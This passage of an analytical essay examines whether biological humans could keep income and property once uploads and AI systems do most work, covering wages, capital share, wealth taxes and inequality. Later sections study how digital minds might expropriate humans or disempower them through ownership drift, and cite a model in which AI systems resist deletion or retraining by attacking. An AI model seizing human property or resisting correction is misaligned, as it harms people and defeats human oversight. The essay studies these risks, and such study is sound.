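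Nick Bostrom extended the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Humans enjoy play, humour and love partly because they once helped our ancestors to reproduce, and Bostrom pointed out that nothing guarantees they will stay useful. In one of his scenarios, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until a great deal of intelligent activity continues but nobody is conscious. In another, minds stay conscious but only work, because any mind that spends resources on enjoyment is outcompeted by those that don't.

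Bostrom offered these as possibilities, and they depend on whether consciousness and enjoyment help a mind do its work. They seem to in humans, since miserable people often do their jobs badly. But that may be true only of human brains, and enjoyment would be safe only until somebody learned to build a mind that works well without it. Some people might accept losing their own influence if uploads carried human concerns into the future, but selection is a reason to doubt that uploads would do so.

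### Groups of copies that act as one

Bostrom thought the most likely escape was a "singleton", a single authority strong enough to control evolution everywhere. Copying might also make a singleton easier to create. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered groups of related uploads whose members would each accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. He called these groups superorganisms, by analogy with colonies of social insects.

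Such a group could save one of its members when she was rested and concentrating well, run a copy of that saved version for each short task, and then delete the copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for work that takes less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies by different methods and keep only the best. If competition had pushed wages down to running costs, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid other uploads for the hardware they needed to stay alive. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them.

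Copies normally drift apart as they have different experiences. A superorganism could prevent this by exhaustively testing a saved mind for loyalty, then replacing each copy of it with a fresh one before its values changed. Shulman imagines a police force with one such copy for each of the other residents, which could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Dictators today depend on officials and soldiers who may delay carrying out orders or change sides. If copies of a loyal mind filled every post, that check on power would largely disappear.

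It isn't clear how many people would accept deletion on these terms. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Agreeing with a thought experiment is easier than accepting deletion, but the survey is some evidence that willing candidates exist, and copying needs very few of them.

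In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain. Teams and firms maintain them fairly well, but nations much less so. A group that allowed only brief copies of one central mind would innovate slowly, because copies adapted to different tasks could not easily merge what they had learned. He also thought property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits. Uploads could agree to the terms of their lives before they existed, including that a life would end when the upload could no longer earn enough to support itself.

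Hanson's reply makes one worldwide superorganism look less likely, and he accepts only that organisations might be somewhat larger than now. But according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects all uploads to be copies of at most about a thousand people, in groups of perhaps billions or trillions that he calls clans. Even if the clans fought each other constantly, any one of them might still outnumber biological humans.

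### Could the copies keep wages up?

The wage argument assumes that uploads do not form a cartel. *The Age of Em*, as quoted on Econlib, states this assumption explicitly, and the 1994 essay assumes in a footnote that there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep wages high. This may be the weakest assumption in the argument, since the members of a clan know each other unusually well.

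Suppose each clan in the lawyer example decided centrally how many copies to make, and no copy could break ranks. A single clan would do best by holding the wage just under $50,000, so that human lawyers stayed away and it had the whole market. With several clans of equal size, a standard model of competition between a few sellers (Cournot's, from 1838) gives this result:

wage = running cost × number of clans ÷ (number of clans − 1)

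| Clans of lawyers | Wage | Copies in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just under $50,000 | about 4,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | about 6,700 |
| 11 | $22,000 | about 9,100 |
| 101 | $20,200 | about 9,900 |

A reviewer of Hanson's book on the blog Bayesian Investor complained that wages "near" subsistence could be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above it, and that the difference matters. In this model, wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence with three clans and 1 per cent above it with 101. But human lawyers lose their jobs in every row. A cartel of uploads would protect uploads' living standards but have no reason to protect anyone else's.

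A clan of copies might not be able to hold its members to the wage it demands. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that any copy facing deletion would rather work for a little less, and that a single defector could found a new clan of copies who would all do the same. Hanson answered that each upload would sign a contract with its clan, which would pay for training and marketing in return for a share of the wages, and that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt.

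Hanson's answer explains why wages have to cover the cost of training, but not why they would stay above that cost or who would stop a copy that ran away with its training. A clan would need either a legal system that tracks down unlicensed copies or members as loyal as those Shulman describes. Hanson calculated that if a clan had one of these, the best workers might be able to take an extra hour of leisure a day.

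### Would there be enough computers?

Copying the file that stores a digital mind costs almost nothing, but running the copy may be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted on LessWrong, estimates that one human upload running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because the details of all its synapses must fit in memory. These figures are very rough, because the author used an AI model for many of the calculations and nobody knows how much detail an upload requires.

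These estimates still suggest that computing power would limit a population explosion of uploads. If the world had computing power equal to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, as the memo assumes, all of it could run only about 2,000 uploads. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, one upload would cost about $350 million a year, which is too expensive for work such as drafting contracts.

This limit may be temporary. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips each, eight billion uploads would need about four million times as much computing power as the world is assumed to have. That is 22 doublings, which would take 22 years at one doubling a year. The memo forecasts that supply will more than double in 2027, and better software could shorten the wait. But shortages of electricity or factories might slow growth long before then. Laws might also restrict copying, though every major country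 would have to enforce them. So biological humans would probably have years of warning between the first upload and the billionth.

### If AI systems do the work instead

AI systems might be much cheaper workers than uploads. Hanson used to think uploads would win this competition. In Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he expected uploads to arrive first, even if they took many centuries. He also expected them to take back jobs that people had already lost to computers. His reason, given in Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, was that evolution made the brain's software highly integrated, while ordinary programs consist of separate modules that are quick to build but also quick to decay. He thought that matching the brain with artificial software would require unrealistically large investments for a long time.

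Companies have since invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, observes that digital intelligence has come from machine learning rather than brain measurement. In *Lena*, a short story about an uploaded man, digitised brains translate languages and write reports late in this century. Language models already do both, and one server with eight chips can run some of them for many users at once. The 2026 memo concludes that human uploads are unlikely to exist before AI systems match people at most work.

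If so, a program takes the lawyer's place in Hanson's argument. Its owners can run as many instances as the work will pay for, and wages still fall towards the running cost, which may be far lower than an upload's. Developers would still select among systems by choosing which to train further, and customers by choosing which to buy, but this selection would not start from human originals. Someone who uploaded after that would enter a labour market where neither uploaded nor biological humans could compete.

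### What uploading would buy

Even if uploads could compete with AI, most of them might be copies of very few people. Hanson told MIT IDE that most uploads would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". If there were 300 of them, a randomly chosen person would have about one chance in 27 million of being among them. In 1994 he thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. The first uploads would have more experience and a record that employers could check, and latecomers would have to pay for an expensive brain scan before they could apply.

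Hanson concluded that delay would make this inequality worse. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held up uploading, so the first people to upload could multiply faster once it began. His conclusion depends on scanning staying expensive compared with copying. The 2026 memo puts the microscope parts for a one-year scan of one human brain at $1–2 billion, so the first group would probably be tiny. But if scanning also became cheap during the delay, many more people could compete from the start.

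Uploading would not get an ordinary person a job. When employers can have any number of copies of the best lawyer, they have little reason to hire the second best, even at a subsistence wage. Uploads who were not chosen for copying would have to live on savings, much as biological humans would.

People who upload but refuse to be copied would still gain something. Hanson wrote that by uploading and resisting copying "you could become effectively immortal", thanks to backups. Running an upload might also cost less than feeding and housing a body. An upload with enough money could think fast enough to follow negotiations that a biological human could only hear about afterwards. But if running at human speed cost $20,000 a year, running 1,000 times faster would cost about $20 million a year, which most people could not afford. Running at a hundredth of human speed would cost $200 a year, so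 savings would last a very long time, but the upload would then think more slowly than people who had stayed biological.

Hanson's advice to get used to leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage" applies to people who upload but refuse to be copied as well as to people who never upload, because a person's share of the future depends on how many copies they make.

People who wanted to be copied were advised to ask themselves, "How much do you value life when it is hard and alien?" They were also advised to consider how quickly they could learn new skills and whether they could get along with people like themselves.

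Even the people who are copied most might have less influence than their numbers suggest. If the contract lawyer had wanted a four-day week, the lenders would have copied somebody else. The first uploads could still greatly shape the future by accident, through traits that don't affect their work. If the lawyer and her 10,000 copies were all Methodists who disliked jazz, their religion and taste in music might spread through the whole profession, because neither affects the drafting of contracts.

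## Ownership: whether people who no longer work can keep a share

If wages fell to the cost of running a computer, few biological humans could live on them. But humans would begin the transition owning nearly everything, including the land, the power stations and the computers that the uploads ran on. The main optimistic argument is that all of humanity could become rentiers, people who live on income from property instead of work, and keep getting richer. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan condensed Hanson's version of this argument to "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon expected people to keep getting richer, while Thomas Malthus expected population growth to hold wages at subsistence.

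### Who could afford to stop working

Hanson argued in Extropy that uploads would reduce the value of people's ability to earn wages, which he thought would still be most of their wealth, but would increase the total value of everything. Most people would therefore gain if they each held a similar mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and if much of the uploads' wages went to repaying those loans.

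Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in a fund that owns a share of the whole economy and pays her 5 per cent a year, or $5,000. If she loses her job, the fund has to pay ten times as much to replace her wage. If its payments grow as fast as the economy, they will reach that level in nearly 80 years at an ordinary growth rate of 3 per cent a year, in five years if the economy doubles every 18 months, and in a little over three months if it doubles every month. In the faster cases, she only needs something to live on until then.

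The loans are a weaker point because they depend on uploads competing with each other for work and on courts enforcing the contracts. A cartel of uploads could end that competition, and whatever its members kept above their running costs would not reach human investors. Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once, if the law allowed it.

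People who own nothing would have no share to keep, however much asset values rose. Hanson told Gizmodo that they "may or may not get charity" from other humans, and that charity from uploads might mainly offer them a chance to become uploads. Employers would have little reason to hire most of them even as uploads, so that offer might not be worth much.

Young workers are also exposed, because most of their wealth is wages they have not yet earned. Hanson wanted them to be able to sell part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. He also worried about people whose savings are all in a house, and about people who could have spread their assets but didn't, and who would later ask politicians to fix the mistake. He thought politicians should then tax uploads rather than ban them, though he noted that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively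 rich.

Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, is less worried. Its *Life after work* argues that full automation would create so much wealth that even a small holding should pay for a comfortable retirement. The company concedes that people with almost no capital might starve, but considers the risk small in rich democracies, which have spent a growing share of their income on welfare as they became richer. But that spending grew while employers needed workers, and the record gives little reassurance to people in other countries.

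### Hammers and hands

How much of the world's income goes to owners depends on how well machines can do without workers. Capital and labour are complements if each becomes more useful when there is more of the other, like hammers and hands. They are substitutes if one can take the other's place. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. The dividing line is an elasticity of one, because of what happens to the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners. In the standard model:

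capital income ÷ wages = constant × (capital per worker)^(1 − 1/elasticity)

Suppose owners receive 40 per cent of income and workers 60 per cent, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold while technology stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the owners' share falls below 1 per cent, because there is far more equipment than the workers can use. If the elasticity is 2, the owners' share rises to 87 per cent, and another hundredfold increase in capital per worker raises it to more than 98 per cent.

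In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied Thomas Piketty's argument about wealth to AI. Piketty, a French economist, argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit until something such as a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. When the rich accumulated more machines, the return on each machine fell and wages rose, which counteracted the concentration of wealth. In developed countries, capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

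They expect this correction to fail once robots can build and operate other robots. An extra machine would no longer need an extra worker to be useful, so its return could stay high however many machines there were, and capital's share of income would approach 100 per cent. Hanson modelled the same switch much earlier, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, computers raise wages at first, while they do only the few jobs that suit them best, and can lower wages once they do most jobs.

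Workers can earn more even as their share of output falls. If total output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, total wages would grow tenfold. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending partly on how scarce natural resources become. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that there is a one in three chance of this happening within 20 years, but adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

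### Which humans would own the future

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

| What the Gini coefficient measures | Value |
|---|---|
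| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in listed companies | probably well over 0.9 |

The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. For comparison, the highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

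Poorer people also tend to own assets that do nothing to produce chips, robots or energy. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing. The companies that grow fastest may be private ones that small investors cannot buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. Trammell was less worried about this on Patel's podcast in June 2026. He said that more than 80 per cent of the value of sizeable companies was still open to public investors, and guessed that buying a share of everything would get easier in the long run.

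Whole countries could end up in the clerk's position, but without savings like hers. Poor countries have grown by bringing in equipment and techniques that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that if workers were no longer needed, a country's income relative to other countries would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

Equal shares of wealth would not stay equal if some people saved more than others. Suppose two families have the same wealth and both earn 30 per cent a year on it. The first reinvests nine-tenths of its income and the second reinvests half, so their fortunes grow at 27 and 15 per cent a year. After 50 years the first family owns more than 99 per cent of their combined wealth, though the second is over a thousand times richer than when it started.

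People's share of wealth also depends on how much risk they take. A gambler who wins an even-money bet 60 per cent of the time will eventually go bust if he stakes everything each time, and his money will grow slowly if he stakes very little. Under the Kelly rule, he stakes 20 per cent of his money each time, which gives the fastest long-run growth. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to people who started rich, saved nearly all their income, took about the Kelly level of risk, and bound themselves and their heirs to go on doing so. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back by working. Wealth would become even more concentrated if the owners never died.

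Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, with particularly high rates on large inheritances. The tax would have to be worldwide, because investors could otherwise shift their capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal sums in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by sending all new investment to the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade if returns were 5 per cent, but within a year if they were 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but see no other way to keep inequality within bounds.

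### When some of the owners are not human

The patient family in that example need not be a human one. Uploads could save part of their wages from the start. AI systems cannot legally own property at present, but the law might change, or they might control companies that do. If humans and digital minds both own wealth, the balance between them depends on how fast each side's wealth grows:

human wealth ÷ digital wealth = starting ratio × exp((gH − gD) × t)

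Here gH and gD are the yearly growth rates of human and digital wealth, and t is the number of years. If humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth, the starting ratio of human to digital wealth is 9. If human wealth grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly, the human share falls to half when exp(0.02 × t) reaches 9, which takes about 110 years.

If humans and digital minds both earned 5 per cent on their wealth, but humans spent two-fifths of their returns while digital minds reinvested everything, human wealth would grow at 3 per cent and digital minds' wealth at 5 per cent, a small gap of two percentage points.

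| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 50 | 77% | 4.5 times |
| 110 | 50% | 27 times |
| 200 | 14% | 400 times |
| 300 | 2% | 8,100 times |

In this table, nobody has stolen anything or broken a contract, and each generation of humans has been at least as rich as the last, unless the population grew as fast as its wealth.

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that digital minds could build up their own capital even if humans owned everything at first, much as industrialists did under Europe's landed aristocracy. The aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners did not understand well enough to know what to charge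 the industrialists who built them. The industrialists therefore kept more of the profits, which they reinvested.

Beren adds that small losses of ownership compound. If 1 per cent of ownership passes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners hold about half after 69 rounds. Beren suspects that incumbents have usually captured less than half of the new value. If they captured exactly half, their share would fall below 1 per cent after seven rounds. Rounds would also come more often in a faster economy. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit cited this argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay and predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero.

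The parallel with the aristocracy is imperfect, because cheap American grain and death duties also hurt British landowners, and they could not buy an index fund. Some stayed rich anyway. The Grosvenor family, which owned the fields that became Mayfair, is still among the richest in Britain, though it has far less political power than its ancestors had. Beren is right that if ownership only passes from humans to digital minds, humans will eventually have none left, but the mathematics doesn't require it to pass in only one direction. A tax on digital minds, or rent that they pay for land, would raise gH and lower gD.

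### Would slow people make better savers?

Humans' wealth might even grow faster than uploads', because a fast mind experiences a longer wait for the same return. Suppose a biological human will put off spending only for a return of at least 3 per cent a year. An upload with the same patience, running 1,000 times faster, will want at least 3 per cent for each year it experiences, which lasts under nine hours of calendar time. An investment that pays 5 per cent per calendar year would earn the upload 0.005 per cent per subjective year. Even if investments kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, the upload would earn only about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, so it would rather spend its money now.

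In Extropy, Hanson argued that if faster uploads could also increase wealth faster, market interest rates would rise with their speed, and slower people would find saving much more tempting. A biological human could lend to uploads at rates that seem very high to the human but low to the uploads, who experience more time in each year.

This advantage depends on fast minds having human tastes, and Hanson's argument about selection gives a reason to doubt that they would keep those tastes. He expected the lineages with the highest long-term returns to win out, and those would be the patient ones. An AI system might not mind waiting. On Patel's podcast, Trammell said that anyone who never tires of having more capital will save more and end up with most of the wealth. Patel added that a few such agents, human or not, would be enough to set the direction of the economy. Slow savers would therefore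 gain wealth relative to the typical fast upload, but both would fall behind the minds that cared most about accumulating it.

### Jobs, taxes and unstated assumptions

Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies, doubts that people would stop working. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he points out that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 per cent did 200 years later, and that people moved into work nobody had foreseen. He expects people to keep wanting art, company and podcasts from other people. He also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if the robots can give everybody everything.

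There is some evidence for the demand he describes. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print by a human than for one by an AI. When told there were 500 copies, they bid much less for the human print but the same for the AI one. So people will pay extra for a human maker, but perhaps only when the work feels personal, which would limit how much one artist can sell.

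Trammell answered by imagining a Mongolian in the distant past asking what people would buy once machines made everything cheap. The Mongolian might have predicted that people would get their fill of yurts and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

Patel raised a problem that matters more for influence, which is that money would flow out of the human economy without much flowing back. Humans would pay other humans for these services, but they would also buy goods from machines, and the machines would have no use for a human barista. These jobs could support people who own nothing by spreading wealth among humans, but they would not stop the human share from shrinking. Uploads might be better customers because they would have human tastes, but other uploads could entertain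 them at their own speed for the price of the electricity.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that the capital share could rise a great deal but argues that reaching 100 per cent takes much stronger assumptions than a large rise does. Either machines have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital has to keep growing faster than labour forever. Capital can do that only if the next machine always earns more each year than the value it loses plus the return savers demand for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, the return must stay above 33 per cent however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 per cent.

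That would be a far better result for people without property. A labour share of 20 per cent in an economy ten times larger would still be more than three times today's total wages. But Albrecht is considering human workers and machines. In Hanson's scenario, uploads also earn wages and could receive most of labour's share, so a high labour share would not ensure that biological humans earned much.

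Albrecht also thinks the proposed tax would hurt the people it is meant to help. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, a tax will make them save less. Firms will then have fewer machines, workers will produce less, and wages will fall. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because savers can avoid it without moving their money abroad, by spending the money instead.

This is a serious objection while most people live on wages, but it weakens as wages matter less. If owners received 90 per cent of all income, a 10 per cent tax on their share would raise 9 per cent of national income, nearly as much as everybody's wages combined. The government could then replace most of what workers lost, as long as the economy didn't shrink much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Dos Capital* that with so much wealth, a very small tax could support everyone, if somebody could still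 enforce it.

Mowshowitz mainly objects to the assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. He grants that their conclusion follows if humans remain the main owners, others respect human property on any scale, and humans can keep making sensible investment decisions when other minds far outmatch theirs. He sees no reason to expect any of this. He thinks AI systems would end up with all the capital if they could own property, because they would be the best investors, and would find it very hard to do business if they could not.

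He is less troubled than Patel by inequality itself. He would happily be a thousand times richer and live without ageing while other people owned galaxies. He thinks the good reason to fear inequality is that enough wealth gives its owners power. Trammell and Patel would share out capital, not only the income from it, for much the same reason.

### What an owner can judge

Wealth gives a person power over something only if she can tell how her money is being used. Beren notes that investors already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about the companies and have more reason to care. An investor who owns a little of every company has hardly any reason to study one of them. If AI systems ran companies in industries that no human understood, humans could lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

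Suppose the clerk is now rich and lives off her investments, and a company in her fund asks shareholders to approve a new kind of mind to manage its research. She has a vote and plenty of time to consider it, but she cannot tell a good design from a dangerous one, so she asks an AI adviser and votes as it recommends. The vote is legally hers, but the adviser's judgement decides it, because she would have voted the other way if it had recommended the opposite.

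She does better if she buys a valley and orders that nobody cut down the trees, because she can walk through it and count them. Her wishes make a difference here, at least while others respect her title to the land. Even with 2 per cent of an enormous economy, humans might be able to buy a great many valleys. They would find it much harder to use their money to make research go well or give digital minds good lives, because they could not check whether they had got what they paid for.

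An owner who uses her wealth in this way also loses part of her share. In Trammell and Patel's account, the people who keep their share reinvest almost everything in whatever grows fastest and bind their heirs to do the same. A fund run on those rules will buy the same assets whoever owns it, so its owner's wishes have no effect. Once she takes money out to buy the valley, her wealth grows more slowly than that of owners who want only growth. In the table, humans fall behind by 2 percentage points a year, which is exactly what they spend on the things they want.

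## Whether digital minds would respect human property

People who live on investments in a digital economy keep their wealth only while others accept that it belongs to them. Suppose biological humans own 90 per cent of everything, do almost none of the work, and think a thousand times more slowly than the digital minds that do it. Those minds would also run the banks, the courts and probably the armies. If they stopped paying dividends, humans might have no way to make them start again.

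According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong essay, robbery of this kind seems worthwhile if the property is worth more, after the cost of stealing it, than what its owner would produce with it. This rule gives some protection to a surgeon, because anyone who ruins her loses her operations, but none to someone who lives only on income from property. The rule describes one robber and one victim, and the essay then discusses whether it still holds in a society with many of each.

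### Why groups that could take over rarely do

In Extropy, Hanson compared uploads to our children, who could one day refuse to repay their student loans or to fund Social Security, the American state pension. He thought short people spare tall people partly out of friendship and partly because attacking one group could lead to attacks on others. Blond people might be next week's victims, "and who knows where it would all end?" He noted that most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members acted together, but they rarely do.

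*The Age of Em*, in a passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib, compares humans among uploads to retirees among workers. Workers could kill all the retirees and take their houses. Hanson wrote that they don't, partly because they have friends and parents among the retired, and partly because it would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. He admitted that workers expect to grow old themselves, while no upload expects to become a biological human. But some uploads would also retire and live on their savings, and they would have reason to worry if fast minds could lawfully rob slow humans.

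Hanson concluded that humans should care less about what robots want and more about which laws they obey. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias), he described a workshop at which two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, which he thought missed the larger point. Someone choosing a foreign country to retire to, he reasoned, would ask about prices, whether she had friends there, and whether she would be safe from theft, rather than study surveys of its people's values. Once robots far surpass humans, he argued, humans mostly need them to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". He added that robots should keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use towards humans, so that they could not easily weaken humans' property rights without weakening their own.

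Robots could respect human property even if they felt no kindness toward humans. The LessWrong essay describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed, so that any strong gang faces a stronger group. Conspirators who wanted to rob humans would have to win over most of the powerful before anyone reported them. Everyone they approached would have a reason to report them, because keeping quiet could be punished. If the conspirators succeeded, each would then live among others who had already plundered one minority and might plunder a minority that included her.

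Both deterrents weaken in the society Hanson himself predicts. It is hard to organise a secret majority among millions of independent people, but he expects most uploads to be copies of a thousand people or fewer. If three clans held most of the power, their leaders could agree in a single meeting to rob humans. An upload could get a fair idea of what the rest of her clan would do by asking what she would do herself. One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* objected that a shared law would protect people only if it also stopped power from becoming so concentrated.

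The fear of being next also depends on some doubt about who would be next. The main worry in the essay is that if no other division in society were as obvious as the one between digital and biological, digital minds could rob everybody with a biological body, treat the robbery as a special case, and feel safe afterwards.

Hanson wanted uploads and humans to live and work together for much the same reason. In Extropy he observed that violence is more common between neighbouring nations, between ethnic groups, and between slaves and masters than between short and tall people. He advised against banishing uploads to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. A society with uploads would at least have some people with ties to both groups, such as a woman who uploaded last year and whose brother did not, but there may be no such people if AI systems arrive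 first.

### A small risk taken a thousand times

Caplan's reply is that each generation of uploads might have good reasons to keep the peace, but there would be too many generations. If p is the chance that one generation seizes human property, and n is the number of generations, then:

risk that it ever happens = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each generation has a 0.1 per cent chance of not leaving humans alone, and a generation lasts 30 subjective years. Uploads running 1,000 times faster than humans would go through 1,000 generations in 30 calendar years. The chance that all of them leave humans alone is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the risk is about 63 per cent. With minds running at human speed, the risk over the same 30 years would be 0.1 per cent.

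Caplan supposed a risk of 0.5 per cent per generation and calculated that humans would face a risk of about 40 per cent each calendar year. His result requires about 102 generations a year, so at 1,000 times human speed each generation would last only about ten subjective years. If generations lasted 30 subjective years, there would be about 33 a year, and the annual risk would be about 15 per cent. The risk over 30 calendar years would still exceed 99 per cent, so this correction hardly helps his opponents.

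The formula assumes that the risk never changes and that each generation's choice is independent of the others. In the table, the first generation always has a 0.1 per cent chance of seizing human property, but the risk for later generations varies.

| What happens to the risk | After 1 year (33 generations) | After 30 years (1,000 generations) |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0.1% | 3% | 63% |
| It halves with each generation | 0.2% | 0.2% |
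| It rises by 0.1 percentage points every 100 generations | 3% | 99.6% |
| It is always 1% (one chance in ten) or always zero | 3% | 10% |

A constant risk fits a society in which every new set of rulers considers robbing humans afresh, as kings once considered invading their neighbours.

A falling risk is consistent with a society in which each generation builds on the promises of the last. Hanson argued for creating such a society in *Chalmers Reply #2*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to the philosopher David Chalmers. He thought that if courts enforced everyone's retirement and bequest contracts simply and consistently, later generations would be reluctant to break them for fear of undermining other contracts. He accepted that this might not work in every scenario.

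The total risk would stay low even if the risk per generation did not halve each time. If it fell to half its first level in the second generation, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the total after 1,000 generations would be about 0.75 per cent. But the risk per generation would have to keep falling. If it fell quickly to 0.01 per cent and stayed there, the total would be about 10 per cent.

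Caplan expects the risk to human property to rise. He wrote on Econlib that within a few of their own generations uploads would develop "a radically separate identity and social network". Uploads would find it hard to maintain old friendships with humans when they live through 33 generations in a year. Copying might slow the separation, since a new copy made from an old file would still remember the people the original knew.

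The temptation to rob humans would probably weaken as digital minds grew richer. Taking everything humans own would make digital minds ten times richer if they held 10 per cent of all wealth, but only 2 per cent richer if they held 98 per cent. The danger may therefore be greatest early on, even though uploads would still have human friends then.

The last row of the table fits a society whose character is fixed but unknown. In Shulman's police force of identical copies, for example, every officer starts from the same saved mind, which is either loyal or disloyal. A thousand generations of officers would therefore share a single risk of disloyalty, and every peaceful year would make it more likely that the mind was loyal.

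Hanson didn't dispute Caplan's arithmetic, but replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan thought he was offering more reassurance than he could. Hanson had called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the upload era, which he said was quite different from telling them not to worry. He expects the era to last a year or two, and could say little about what would follow. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent per generation, humans would have about a 6 per cent chance of losing their property within two years.

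In a rejoinder for Econlib (2016), Caplan asked again, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?" He and Hanson debated in public that October. Caplan then wrote for Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted a 30 per cent chance that uploads would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant "at most, not at least" 30 per cent.

A 30 per cent risk in one year equals about 1 per cent per 30-year generation, which is ten times the figure in the table. The 30 per cent figure also covers only extermination, and uploads could take people's property without killing anybody. Even if the true risk is well below Hanson's ceiling, under his argument biological humans would have fair odds of keeping their property through the upload era, but no security afterwards.

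### Making peace pay

Hanson and Caplan both ask whether uploads would be restrained enough to leave humans alone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how the law could make peace more beneficial than war. They consider AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. Under present law, the company that owns such a system may delete or retrain it, so the system has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first.

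They model this as a game called a prisoner's dilemma, with invented payoffs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can today. Humans and AI systems could then make many small bargains that courts can enforce, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 units to each side, after 1,667 of them both sides have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. AI systems with property would also have something to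 lose, whereas a system that expects its owner to delete it whatever it does has no reason to fear a fine.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. But in these cases both sides were human and could do useful work.

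The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more bargains were needed, but that is true only for very patient traders. If waiting reduces the value of each successive bargain by more than 0.06 per cent, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. A digital mind that ran at 1,000 times human speed and traded with one human once a day would wait 2.7 subjective years between bargains. If it discounted the future by 3 per cent a subjective year, it would value an endless series at about 39. Trading with billions of humans at once would raise the total, but the gap in speed would still make peace less attractive to the faster side.

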